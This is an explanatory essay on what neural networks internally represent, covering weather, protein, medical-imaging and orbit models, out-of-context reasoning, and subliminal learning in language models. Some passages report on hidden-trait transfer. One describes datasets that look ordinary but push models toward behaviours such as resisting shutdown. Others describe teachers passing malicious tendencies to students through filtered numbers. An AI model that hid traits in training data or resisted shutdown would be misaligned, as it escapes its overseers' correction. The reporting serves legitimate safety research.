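Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used better controls to test two GraphCast features, one active where air rises strongly in storms and the other where air near the surface rotates. In forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening cyclones, they held each feature at its usual storm-free level. The forecast drop in central pressure shrank by a median of 2.5 hectopascals for the first feature and 3.0 for the second. Features unrelated to storms but active about as often made a difference of less than 0.1 hectopascals. This is good evidence that GraphCast uses both storm features.

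Strengthening the features brought the forecasts closer to ERA5, with median error reductions of 51 and 42 per cent. These figures use the best strength for each storm, which nobody could know beforehand. When Gu and Last chose the strength using the other six storms, the rising-air feature gave a median error of 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the unaltered forecast's 6.4. The rotation feature cut the error to 2.5, but a simple statistical correction based on the other storms' errors cut it to 2.3.

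Some features are active at the same points in GraphCast's mesh whatever the weather, even when an experimenter rotates the entire atmosphere around the globe. Surprisingly, switching off one of these features raised the error in a standard measure of two-day forecasts by 19 per cent. Switching off a land-related feature with similar coverage had almost no effect, and many other mesh features mattered less than that first one.

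GraphCast therefore relies on at least one internal pattern that stands for nothing in the atmosphere. An office forecaster might likewise depend on a unit that marks each reading's position in its input. Switching off that unit would damage the forecast, and someone who already believed the unit represented people might take the damage as confirmation. The office test guards against this mistake by checking whether the forecast changes in the way an extra person would change it. Gu and Last named their storm features from statistical associations, and they say that the names don't establish what the features represent.

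### Objects, sentiment and protein contacts

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues examined a network trained to sort photographs into types of scene, such as bedrooms and streets. They collected the images that activated each unit most strongly and asked people what those images had in common. Many units responded to particular objects, although the training labels named only scenes.

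In a later study, *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues switched off the few units that mattered most for a given type of scene, and the network became much worse at recognising it. So the network used those units, though the objects they responded to were plainly visible in the photographs.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A classifier that used only this unit was about 92 per cent accurate on film reviews, nearly as good as one that used all the units. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews, respectively.

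Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that a classifier trained without the sentiment unit did almost as well as one trained with it, and that 100 randomly chosen units could do better than the sentiment unit alone. These findings are compatible with the earlier results because the sentiment unit could influence what the network wrote while many other units also held information about sentiment.

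Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the links of a protein chain. The chain folds up, so amino acids far apart along it may end up touching. When one of two touching amino acids changes during evolution, the other often changes to compensate. A model can therefore predict a missing amino acid better by using the one it touches.

In *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2021) fitted a simple readout to the attention patterns of protein language models, using the known structures of only 20 proteins. The readout predicted contacts in other proteins better than the leading method that learned from sequences alone.

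Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, concluded that the model they studied relies on stored statistics about which short stretches of sequence occur together, rather than working out from physics how a new chain would fold. For familiar kinds of protein, a readout of contacts would look much the same either way.

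### Race in chest X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from medical images, including chest X-rays. When the researchers compared X-rays from two randomly chosen patients, one recorded as a given race and one not, the networks gave the first patient the higher score for that race between 91 and 99 per cent of the time. Body mass index, breast density and the diseases in the dataset didn't account for this, and the networks still did well on heavily degraded images.

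These experiments used recorded race as the label, so they show that the images contain information about race, just as occupancy models show that carbon dioxide readings contain information about people. It doesn't follow that a network trained to detect disease also represents race, or that its diagnoses depend on it.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined whether such models use race. Using two large public collections of X-rays, the researchers trained networks only on disease labels, froze them and fitted a new final layer to predict race. They concluded that this test alone couldn't show whether the networks used race to detect disease. A feature that helps detect disease may also differ slightly between racial groups, and the new layer can combine many such differences to predict race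 even if they don't affect the diagnosis.

Glocker and colleagues therefore added two checks. In one, they looked at the main directions in which the disease network's activity varied from patient to patient. If the directions that separated healthy patients from sick ones had also separated racial groups, that would have suggested a link between race and diagnosis. They found little such overlap. For comparison, they also trained networks to predict disease, sex and race together, to see what the activity looks like when training rewards representing all three.

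The other check concerned the networks' errors, which differed between racial groups. The groups in the test data also differed in age and in how common each disease was. When the researchers resampled the data to even out these differences, the gaps in error rates became smaller but didn't disappear.

So they found no clear sign that the disease networks used race, but they couldn't rule it out, because they didn't change the information about race inside a network and check whether the diagnosis changed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found more reason for concern in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Across many disease networks, those whose activity better predicted patients' demographic group also tended to have larger performance gaps between groups. This is a correlation across networks, so it doesn't show that any one of them bases a diagnosis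 on race either.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Unlike the cases above, Vafa and colleagues, whose study also included the Othello tests described earlier, reported a negative result. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each example listed the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and the network had to predict the next position. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

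The simulation moved the planets according to Newton's law of gravitation. The force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. The masses, velocities and forces influenced the data, but the sequences listed only positions. The question was whether the network had learned to work with those hidden quantities.

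Vafa and colleagues tested how the network learned new tasks rather than probing its activity. They reasoned that a network that already represents masses, positions and velocities should readily learn other quantities that depend on them in a simple way. They made 100 small datasets, each with a different weighted sum of those quantities as its target, and trained a separate copy of the network further on each one. They then compared each copy's answers for pairs of orbits. If two orbits are in nearly the same state, a copy's answer for one should closely predict its answer for the other. They ran the same procedure on simple models that received the true state. The transformer's copies behaved very differently from these models, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

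In a more direct test, they trained the network further on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In three of the formulas, the force didn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a model that had received the true state.

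Part of the task may have been impossible. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so when the planets don't pull on one another, as in this simulation, a heavy planet and a light one can follow practically the same path, although the force on the heavy one is larger. The mass can then hardly be inferred from the orbit, and no network could give the exact force for an unfamiliar solar system. This would explain only part of the failure. The distance follows directly from the positions, so the predicted force should still have fallen with the square of the distance. And in our own solar system, the network could have learned what it needed to know about each planet's mass from the sample of true forces.

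A simpler experiment in the same study gave a more mixed result. Networks learned to predict the legal moves of a walker on a line with five positions, and all their top predictions were legal. Vafa and colleagues then adapted the networks to new labels and tested whether they treated two move histories alike when both ended at the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and an untrained one scored 0.27. An older type of recurrent network scored 0.78. Training had given the networks some tendency to organise histories by position, and the strength of that tendency depended on their design.

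MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa as saying that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go". In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem largely to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary symbol, so at the start of training nothing marked neighbouring bins as close together. After training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from the network's code for its bin had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. Without an accurate map of positions, a network can't work out the distances it needs to calculate forces.

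Liu, Sanborn and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the inputs during training to stop small errors from building up over a long forecast. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and probed its activity for the force in Newton's account and for the shape of the ellipse, which Johannes Kepler used to describe orbits before anyone could explain them.

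| Past positions the network could see | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it. With only two, it has too little of the path to do this, and the force becomes the easier quantity to read. The networks with longer histories represented the force causing the motion less clearly but predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

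The result for the force needs the same caution as the headcount in the office. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, a planet's position $r_t$ and the force per unit of mass $F_t$ are related by

$$F_t \approx \frac{r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

The horizontal and vertical parts of the force are therefore weighted sums of the forecast position and the last two positions. A linear probe could find them in any network that holds those positions, even one that never calculates a force. But the probe also read the force's overall strength accurately, which it couldn't have done this way because the strength is not a weighted sum of positions.

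Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used linear probes, so their evidence shows that the force can be decoded from the networks. Vafa and colleagues had used a more demanding test, which checked whether a network uses the same physics when it learns a new task. A network could pass the probe test and still fail this one. To answer the original objection, someone would have to train the networks that are given only two positions further on a few true forces, then check whether they predict forces correctly in solar systems not in their training data.

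## Language models that pick up facts and traits their training data never states

The orbit networks started from random weights, so anything they learned about planets came from lists of positions. Language models have usually learned far more before they start a new task. Developers first pretrain them to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers have fine-tuned such models on distances, coin flips and strings of numbers, and found that the models' answers then included facts or preferences that no example mentioned.

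Two processes produce these results. In some experiments, the examples are evidence about the world, and the model combines many of them to infer something that none of them states. In others, another model wrote the examples, and learning to imitate its output makes the trained model resemble it in unrelated ways.

### Working out a city from distances

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on facts about five places with code names such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, and others gave compass directions. The places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but no example linked a code name to its city. Most of the roughly 5,000 examples for each place compared it with one of 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.

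One distance puts City 50337 somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another city usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and one more settles which point it is. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance, but such errors average out. If the 500 cities lie evenly in all directions, the best estimate of the position is typically off by about

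$$115 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{500}} \approx 7 \text{ km}$$

north to south, and the same east to west, where 115 kilometres is the standard deviation of the added errors. Rounding the distances makes this only slightly worse. The location is therefore carried by the data, though no single example contains it.

When the researchers asked the fine-tuned models which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time. Given five foods to choose from, four of them from neighbouring countries, they put 57 per cent of their probability on the right one. The questions contained no distances and the models wrote out no reasoning, so their weights must have held the answer, much as the family-tree network's weights held Colin's generation.

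A model might answer "Paris" for any unidentified city because Paris is famous. Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often the models named each city when asked about randomly chosen code names. A model that had learned the five cities but not which code name belonged to which would average 20 per cent. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the fine-tuned models with the original GPT-3.5 and tried difficult alternatives, such as London and Berlin, or Lyon and Marseille.

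The models had a substantial hint, because every example opened with an instruction explaining that a GPS company gives cities ID numbers and that the model had access to their real names. The models only had to work out which real city each code stood for.

### Coins, functions and hidden bits

The same study included four other tasks.

| Task | What the examples contained | What the model had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
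|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of four named coins | How biased each coin was | Usually knew the direction of the bias, but not its size |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | Each function's formula | Could define most of the simple functions, but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Groups of three inputs and outputs, each group from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, though better than the baseline |
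| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | The value of each hidden variable | 80 per cent of its probability on the right value |

The coin task shows how many examples a model may have to combine. Some models were trained on flips of a coin that landed on its favoured side 70 per cent of the time, others on flips of a coin that did so 80 per cent of the time. Even an ideal statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell the two coins apart with 90 per cent reliability. All the models preferred the answer 0.8, which was wrong for those trained on the 70 per cent coin. But the models had retained information about the bias that their preferred answer didn't reveal. Those trained on the 80 per cent coin preferred 0.8 more strongly, and the researchers used this difference to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

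The mixture task is the most like an unlabelled sensor feed, because its examples neither name the hidden thing nor hint that it exists. The weak result on this task suggests that a name such as "City 50337" helps, perhaps by giving the model something to associate with what it learns.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and parity tasks when it was given up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them. The researchers hadn't optimized the prompting method, but its failure makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned models were recalling examples and solving the problem again for each question.

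Prior knowledge could also mislead the models. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models identified it as Istanbul, even when given distances to nearby Turkish cities. The two cities are about 350 kilometres apart, so accurate use of the distances should be enough to tell them apart. But the models' distance predictions in the main experiment were typically off by 283 kilometres, so the models seem to have located each place only roughly and then favoured a famous city in the area. The researchers chose five famous cities for this reason, so the 56 per cent result comes from favourable cases.

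### Risky choices and old bird names

Later experiments applied the same approach to other kinds of hidden fact, including features of a model's own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to pick one of two options consistently, for example always the riskier one. In some circumstances the models could describe themselves as risky, although their training contained only the choices.

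Betley and colleagues also found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names can make it answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite this as one of the few dozen known cases of such side effects. A likely explanation is that old bird names appear mainly in old books, so a model trained on many books can make all the names more probable at once by writing like a person of that period. The fine-tuning neither rewards nor discourages extending this style to subjects other than birds. The explanation is still unsettled. Ye and colleagues list several competing theories and argue that researchers have had too few examples to test them.

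They therefore automated the search for more and produced 6,575 small datasets. Most of these look like ordinary training material but push a model towards one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. They showed 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time. So if a person reads the data and doesn't see a trait, that is weak evidence that the data don't contain it.

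Models can also connect unrelated facts. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five language models and concluded that one mechanism produces both sound and false inferences. The models associate facts that occur together in training and extend the association to new cases, whether or not one fact causes the other. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses a more selective kind of learning, in which models learn more from sources that proved reliable earlier in training. A model's ability to state a hidden fact doesn't by itself show that it used the evidence well.

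### A love of owls passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the other phenomenon, subliminal learning, in a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. In their best-known experiment, they told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't purely numerical, fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest, and then asked the student for its favourite animal. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that the student named owls in over 60 per cent of its answers, against a baseline of about 12 per cent.

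Other groups have reproduced the effect with other animals. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) prompted a teacher model to love wolves and fine-tuned student models on 10,000 of its number sequences. Before fine-tuning, 8.9 per cent of the model's answers mentioned wolves. Afterwards, the share was 50.4 per cent with the model's default opening instruction, and 97.9 per cent when the opening instruction in both training and testing identified the model as ChatGPT.

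The evidence suggests that students don't pick up a trait from meaningful numbers that the filter missed. When Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that gave malicious answers, they also removed numbers with associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still became more likely to give malicious answers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* quotes a policy researcher, Merve Hickok, who suspected that meaningful references had survived. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't pick out those associated with a trait better than chance. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that shuffling the numbers within each response also destroys the effect, which would be surprising if particular numbers carried the trait.

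The strongest reason to reject a hidden reference is that the effect depends on which model is the student. A meaningful clue about owls should work on any model that understands it, but Cloud and colleagues found that the love of owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model from Alibaba.

Later results show some transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student fine-tuned on them named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings. A student based on Meta's Llama did so in only a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before fine-tuning. Each setting was run only once. The study also cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary prose, which can carry more meaning past a filter.

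### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated that experiment in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student began with the same random weights as the teacher and learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student received no digits or labels in training, it classified real digits correctly 55 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 10 per cent by chance.

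A short calculation explains how this is possible. Write $\theta_0$ for the shared starting weights and $\Delta$ for the change that learning digits made to the teacher's weights. Let $J$ be the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on the extra outputs. For small changes, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

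$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \| J\Delta \|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the change the teacher made. If that change affects the extra outputs, the student's step points partly in the same direction. And if the teacher's change was one small gradient descent step on its digit loss, the student's step lowers the student's digit loss too.

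In a network with only two weights, suppose learning digits changes the teacher's weights by $+3$ and $-1$. If the extra output is the sum of the weights, it rises by 2. That output doesn't show how much each weight changed, so training a student to match it raises both weights equally, in proportion to $(2, 2)$. The student's second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product with the teacher's change is positive, $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 2 = 4$, so the student moves in the teacher's direction overall.

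If the two networks start from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs has nothing to do with digits. Matching the outputs then moves the student's weights in a direction that depends mainly on the initial mismatch, and the guarantee no longer holds. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) confirmed in experiments that the effect requires the shared start. They also showed that copying the extra outputs can improve digit classification only by changing the earlier layers that both sets of outputs use, because the connections leading to each set are separate.

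*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the theorem guarantees only the direction of the student's first update near the shared start, while real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora measured the later updates. These were almost at right angles to the updates that would have taught the student digits, but on 78 per cent of steps they had a small component in the same direction. When the experimenters removed that component from each update, the student copied the extra outputs just as well but classified only 10 per cent of digits correctly.

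### How the trait gets into a language model

The theorem doesn't strictly cover a teacher that has only been told to love owls, because an instruction leaves its weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such an instruction acts much like adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar direction. Resetting the student's activity along that direction to its level before fine-tuning removed more than half of the preference.

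This also helps explain which traits pass to students. In one Qwen model, adding the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made it name those animals, and students didn't acquire preferences for them. Directions also helped predict number sequences mainly when the same model had written the sequences. A direction taken from OLMo, a model from another developer, made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

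Nief and colleagues question how robust the effect is in language models. Most experiments use a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains a small addition made of two narrow matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the addition can be, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The preference was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the experimenters trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt: the wolf students mentioned wolves 50.4 per cent of the time with the same standard opening instruction in training and testing, but only 12.9 per cent without it. The digit student learned with all its weights free to change, however, so calling subliminal learning in general an "artifact" would overstate the case.

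Early experiments used simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, that a pretrained model already has some tendency to express. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a skill the student couldn't have had before training. They taught a language model, the teacher, to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. They then trained the student on the teacher's word lists and answers to ordinary requests, after removing digits and words related to the task. The student predicted the network's outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.38, compared with 0.92 for the teacher and 0.27 for a simple linear formula fitted to the true examples. The skill transferred only when the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words. Training on the text alone gave an $R^2$ of zero.

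Training on a teacher model's text alone was enough to improve a skill the student model already had in part. The teacher had been trained to count letters, and training the student on its answers to unrelated questions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In a version of the experiment with weaker transfer, a student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions stayed at 26.6 per cent.

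### Evidence about the world and traces of a model

A person with a globe and a pair of compasses could work out from the examples that City 50337 is Paris, and so could a different language model that knew some geography. The owl numbers contain information about the teacher, because its instruction slightly changed which numbers it wrote. But a reader can use that information only with the original model, or one very like it, to show how a love of owls would alter the numbers.

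The city model represents a fact about something outside itself and can use it to answer questions about food, while the owl student's own preferences change to resemble the teacher's. The student needn't represent the teacher or its preference for owls. Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025) objects to the word "subliminal" for a related reason. In psychology, the word describes stimuli that people could normally interpret but that are too faint or brief to notice, whereas these numbers have no meaning for people to interpret.

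Subliminal learning therefore can't explain how an air-quality forecaster might come to track people, because the gas in an office isn't the output of a network with the same starting weights. The effect could arise only if engineers trained one forecaster on another's predictions. Suppose they taught a teacher network to count people, then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy the teacher's carbon dioxide forecasts. The student might get better at counting people, even if the inputs were random noise, partly because its weights had moved towards the teacher's.

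### What pretraining contributes

Press accounts often leave out that the students were already trained before fine-tuning. The headline of a Live Science article by Hughes, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, refers to "zero references to violence in training data". That can be true only of the fine-tuning data. A network trained only on numbers couldn't name an owl, but the students were versions of models such as GPT-4.1, which had been trained on a great deal of text about violence and owls before they received any of the teacher's numbers.

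In the city task, pretraining supplies almost everything except the location of City 50337. It gives the model the positions of Sydney and hundreds of other cities, the name of the city that matches the distances, and the dishes people eat there. A network trained from scratch on the same distances might well learn a map with City 50337 in the right place relative to the others, but it would have no way to connect that place with the word "Paris" or with France.

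Subliminal learning doesn't require pretraining, since it occurred in digit networks that shared only random initial weights. In the language-model experiments, pretraining provides both the shared starting point and the concept of an owl, which a small change can strengthen.

A forecaster trained from scratch on carbon dioxide readings resembles the network given only distances. It may develop a quantity that rises by one unit whenever somebody enters, but it had no text from which to learn that people breathe, that offices fill at nine, or that people exist. The claim that it has the concept of a person therefore needs far more support than the same claim about a language model.

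Fine-tuning a language model on the office readings would supply the missing knowledge, but the model could then attribute the rise in carbon dioxide to people because of text it was trained on earlier, whatever the readings show. Experimenters would need a baseline like the one for the code names. For instance, they could give different codes to two offices with identical descriptions, keep one office empty, and test whether the fine-tuned model can identify the empty one.

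## Whether the representation is of people, of traffic or of the calendar

A network trained only on air-quality readings has no labels for its internal quantities, so researchers have to decide what they represent. On most days, the number of people in an office and the traffic outside rise and fall together with the working calendar, so a quantity that tracks one of the three also tracks the others fairly well. If headcount and traffic have an hourly correlation of 0.9, a linear probe on a network that tracks only traffic can explain 81 per cent of the variation in headcount.

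### Different causes, identical readings

Suppose a network receives two readings an hour, carbon dioxide from inside the office and nitrogen dioxide from the street. Let $s_1$ be the number of people in the office and $s_2$ the amount of traffic, each expressed as a deviation from its average and rescaled to have a variance of 1. To keep the example simple, assume that the two are independent and follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, that the indoor reading $x_1$ equals $s_1$, and that the outdoor reading $x_2$ equals $s_2$. Now define two other quantities:

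$$u_1 = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{s_2-s_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $u_1$ measures how busy the area is overall, and $u_2$ measures how much busier the street is than the office. On a graph of people against traffic, this amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. Both new quantities have a variance of 1, and their covariance is half the difference between the two original variances, which is zero. Gaussian quantities produced in this way are independent whenever their covariance is zero, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ have exactly the same distribution as people and traffic. They also account for the readings perfectly:

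$$x_1 = \frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

So there are two explanations of the same data. In one, people determine the indoor reading and traffic determines the outdoor reading. In the other, overall busyness and the difference between street and office together determine both readings. The two explanations give every set of readings the same probability, so we can't choose between them by collecting more readings. Rotating by any other angle gives another explanation.

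It helps that real headcounts aren't Gaussian, because if the readings are weighted sums of independent causes, and at most one cause is Gaussian, the data identify the causes up to their order, sign and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that this no longer works if the causes can combine in more complicated ways. For example, one could replace each carbon dioxide reading with its percentile, and each nitrogen dioxide reading with its percentile among hours with the same carbon dioxide reading. The two percentiles are always independent, so they could be the hidden causes. Starting with nitrogen dioxide gives a different pair that fits equally well.

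In 2019, Locatello and colleagues extended the point to methods that try to give each hidden cause its own place in a network without using labels. Their proof stretches each cause into a Gaussian, rotates the results and stretches them back. The new causes have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new cause is a mixture of all the old ones. The team also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven image datasets. The settings and the random starting point seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without labels.

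A network that fits the data well may have learned the right causes, but a good fit is not enough to show that it has. Something else has to favour those causes, such as the network's design or further information.

### What the order of the readings adds

The rotation example treated each hour as a separate draw, but real readings come in order. Suppose the headcount in one hour has a correlation of 0.9 with the headcount in the next, while for traffic the figure is only 0.5. People and traffic still don't predict each other. Their rotated substitutes do, because

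$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(u_1(t),\,u_2(t+1)\big) = \frac{0.5-0.9}{2} = -0.2$$

If the area is unusually busy overall this hour, the street will probably be less busy relative to the office in the next hour, because street traffic returns to normal sooner. Requiring the causes to be independent over time, as well as at each moment, therefore rules out the rotated pair. The method fails if people and traffic take equally long to return to normal, because the covariance is then zero again.

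Similar results hold for more complicated mixtures. Hyvärinen and Morioka showed in 2017 that the order of the data can identify the causes if each depends strongly enough on its own past, in a way that isn't close to Gaussian. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner showed in 2019 that side information, such as a time stamp, can do the same. The causes must be independent given the side information, and their distributions must change enough as it changes. In both cases the causes may be recovered in any order and with their scales distorted, so a unit might follow the logarithm of the headcount instead of the headcount.

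An office doesn't fit these assumptions well. The theorems require that the observations determine the causes, but different combinations of occupancy, window position and fan speed can produce the same carbon dioxide reading. They also require the causes to be independent, but the number of people in the office and the amount of traffic both follow the working week. Giving the model the hour and the day helps, because the two are probably almost unrelated at a given hour on a given day of the week. A train strike or a snowfall would still affect both. Even if every assumption held, the theorems would recover a quantity without identifying what it represents.

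### Right answers with the wrong meanings

Labels don't always solve the problem. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reviews a failure in systems that combine a neural network with written rules. The network turns an input into named concepts, and the rules turn those concepts into an answer, but training supplies only the correct answers.

In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car receives camera images and must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that outputs "red light" whenever it receives an image of a pedestrian will still stop the car every time. They call this a reasoning shortcut, because the system gets the labels right while giving its concepts the wrong meanings. If somebody reuses the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then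 drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

The same thing can happen with ventilation. Suppose the concepts are "people" and "stove", and the rule is to run the fan if people are in the room or the stove is on. The last column of the table shows another label the builders might add later.

| People in the room | Stove on | Run the fan | Warn about an unattended stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
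| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A network trained only on the fan label can represent each of the three situations that need the fan as any one of the three and still give the right answer. There are therefore $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ possible ways to assign the concepts, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. In some of the shortcuts, the "people" concept is active whenever the stove is on. More data can't rule out the shortcuts, since all 27 assignments get every label right.

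With the warning label added, the empty room with the stove on has a pair of answers that no other situation shares. The two situations with people in the room still share a pair, which leaves $2 \times 2 = 4$ assignments. In all four, the concept "people" is correct, and errors are possible only about whether the stove is on when people are present. So a well-chosen extra task can fix the meaning of a concept without anyone labelling it directly, and Marconato and colleagues list training on several tasks among the remedies. They also prove that if the count of shortcuts is zero and the rules meet a technical condition on uncertain concepts, any network that fits the labels perfectly must have the right concepts.

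The remedy works only if the input contains the information needed to tell people from stoves. Pedestrians and red lights look different, so camera images contain the information needed to tell them apart, even though the training doesn't require the model to use it. A record of carbon dioxide may not contain the information needed to separate people from stoves.

### Cases that separate the candidates

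A gas stove can give off as much carbon dioxide as several people. Burning a litre of methane produces a litre of carbon dioxide, so a small one-kilowatt burner gives off roughly 100 litres an hour, as much as five or six seated adults. The burner also gives off nitrogen dioxide, which an indoor sensor for that gas would detect. A canister of compressed carbon dioxide releases no nitrogen dioxide, and with its valve set to 18 litres an hour, it affects a carbon dioxide sensor just as one adult does.

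Suppose researchers find a quantity inside the two-sensor network that is high at 11 a.m. on an ordinary Tuesday. The table shows what it should do in other situations, depending on whether it tracks people, traffic or the calendar.

| Situation | People in the office | Any indoor source of CO2 | Indoor CO2 level | Traffic exhaust | Working calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public holiday on a Tuesday | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
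| Ordinary Tuesday, all vehicles electric | High | High | High | Low | High |
| Ordinary Tuesday, crowded office, very strong ventilation | High | High | Low | High | High |
| Sunday, empty office, canister open | Low | High | High | Low | Low |

The holiday test works best if the network receives the time and day but no list of holidays. A network without a clock has to infer the calendar from the gases, so even a quantity that follows the calendar would fall on a holiday as the morning's low readings came in. With eight weekday holidays a year, the calendar and the presence of people diverge on only about one weekday in thirty, so training does little to make the network represent them separately.

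Electric vehicles create traffic without exhaust. Like the lockdowns of 2020, they break the usual link between nitrogen dioxide and people, so a quantity that tracked people would have to be based on something other than nitrogen dioxide.

Suppose the crowded office holds eight people and the fan brings in 400 cubic metres of outdoor air an hour. Carbon dioxide settles at $8 \times 0.018 / 400$, or 360 ppm, above the outdoor level, the same as for one person with the usual 50 cubic metres an hour. The level alone would suggest a single occupant. But the fan replaces the room's air every seven and a half minutes instead of every hour, so the concentration settles much sooner after people arrive. A network that estimates the ventilation from this speed could still track the headcount.

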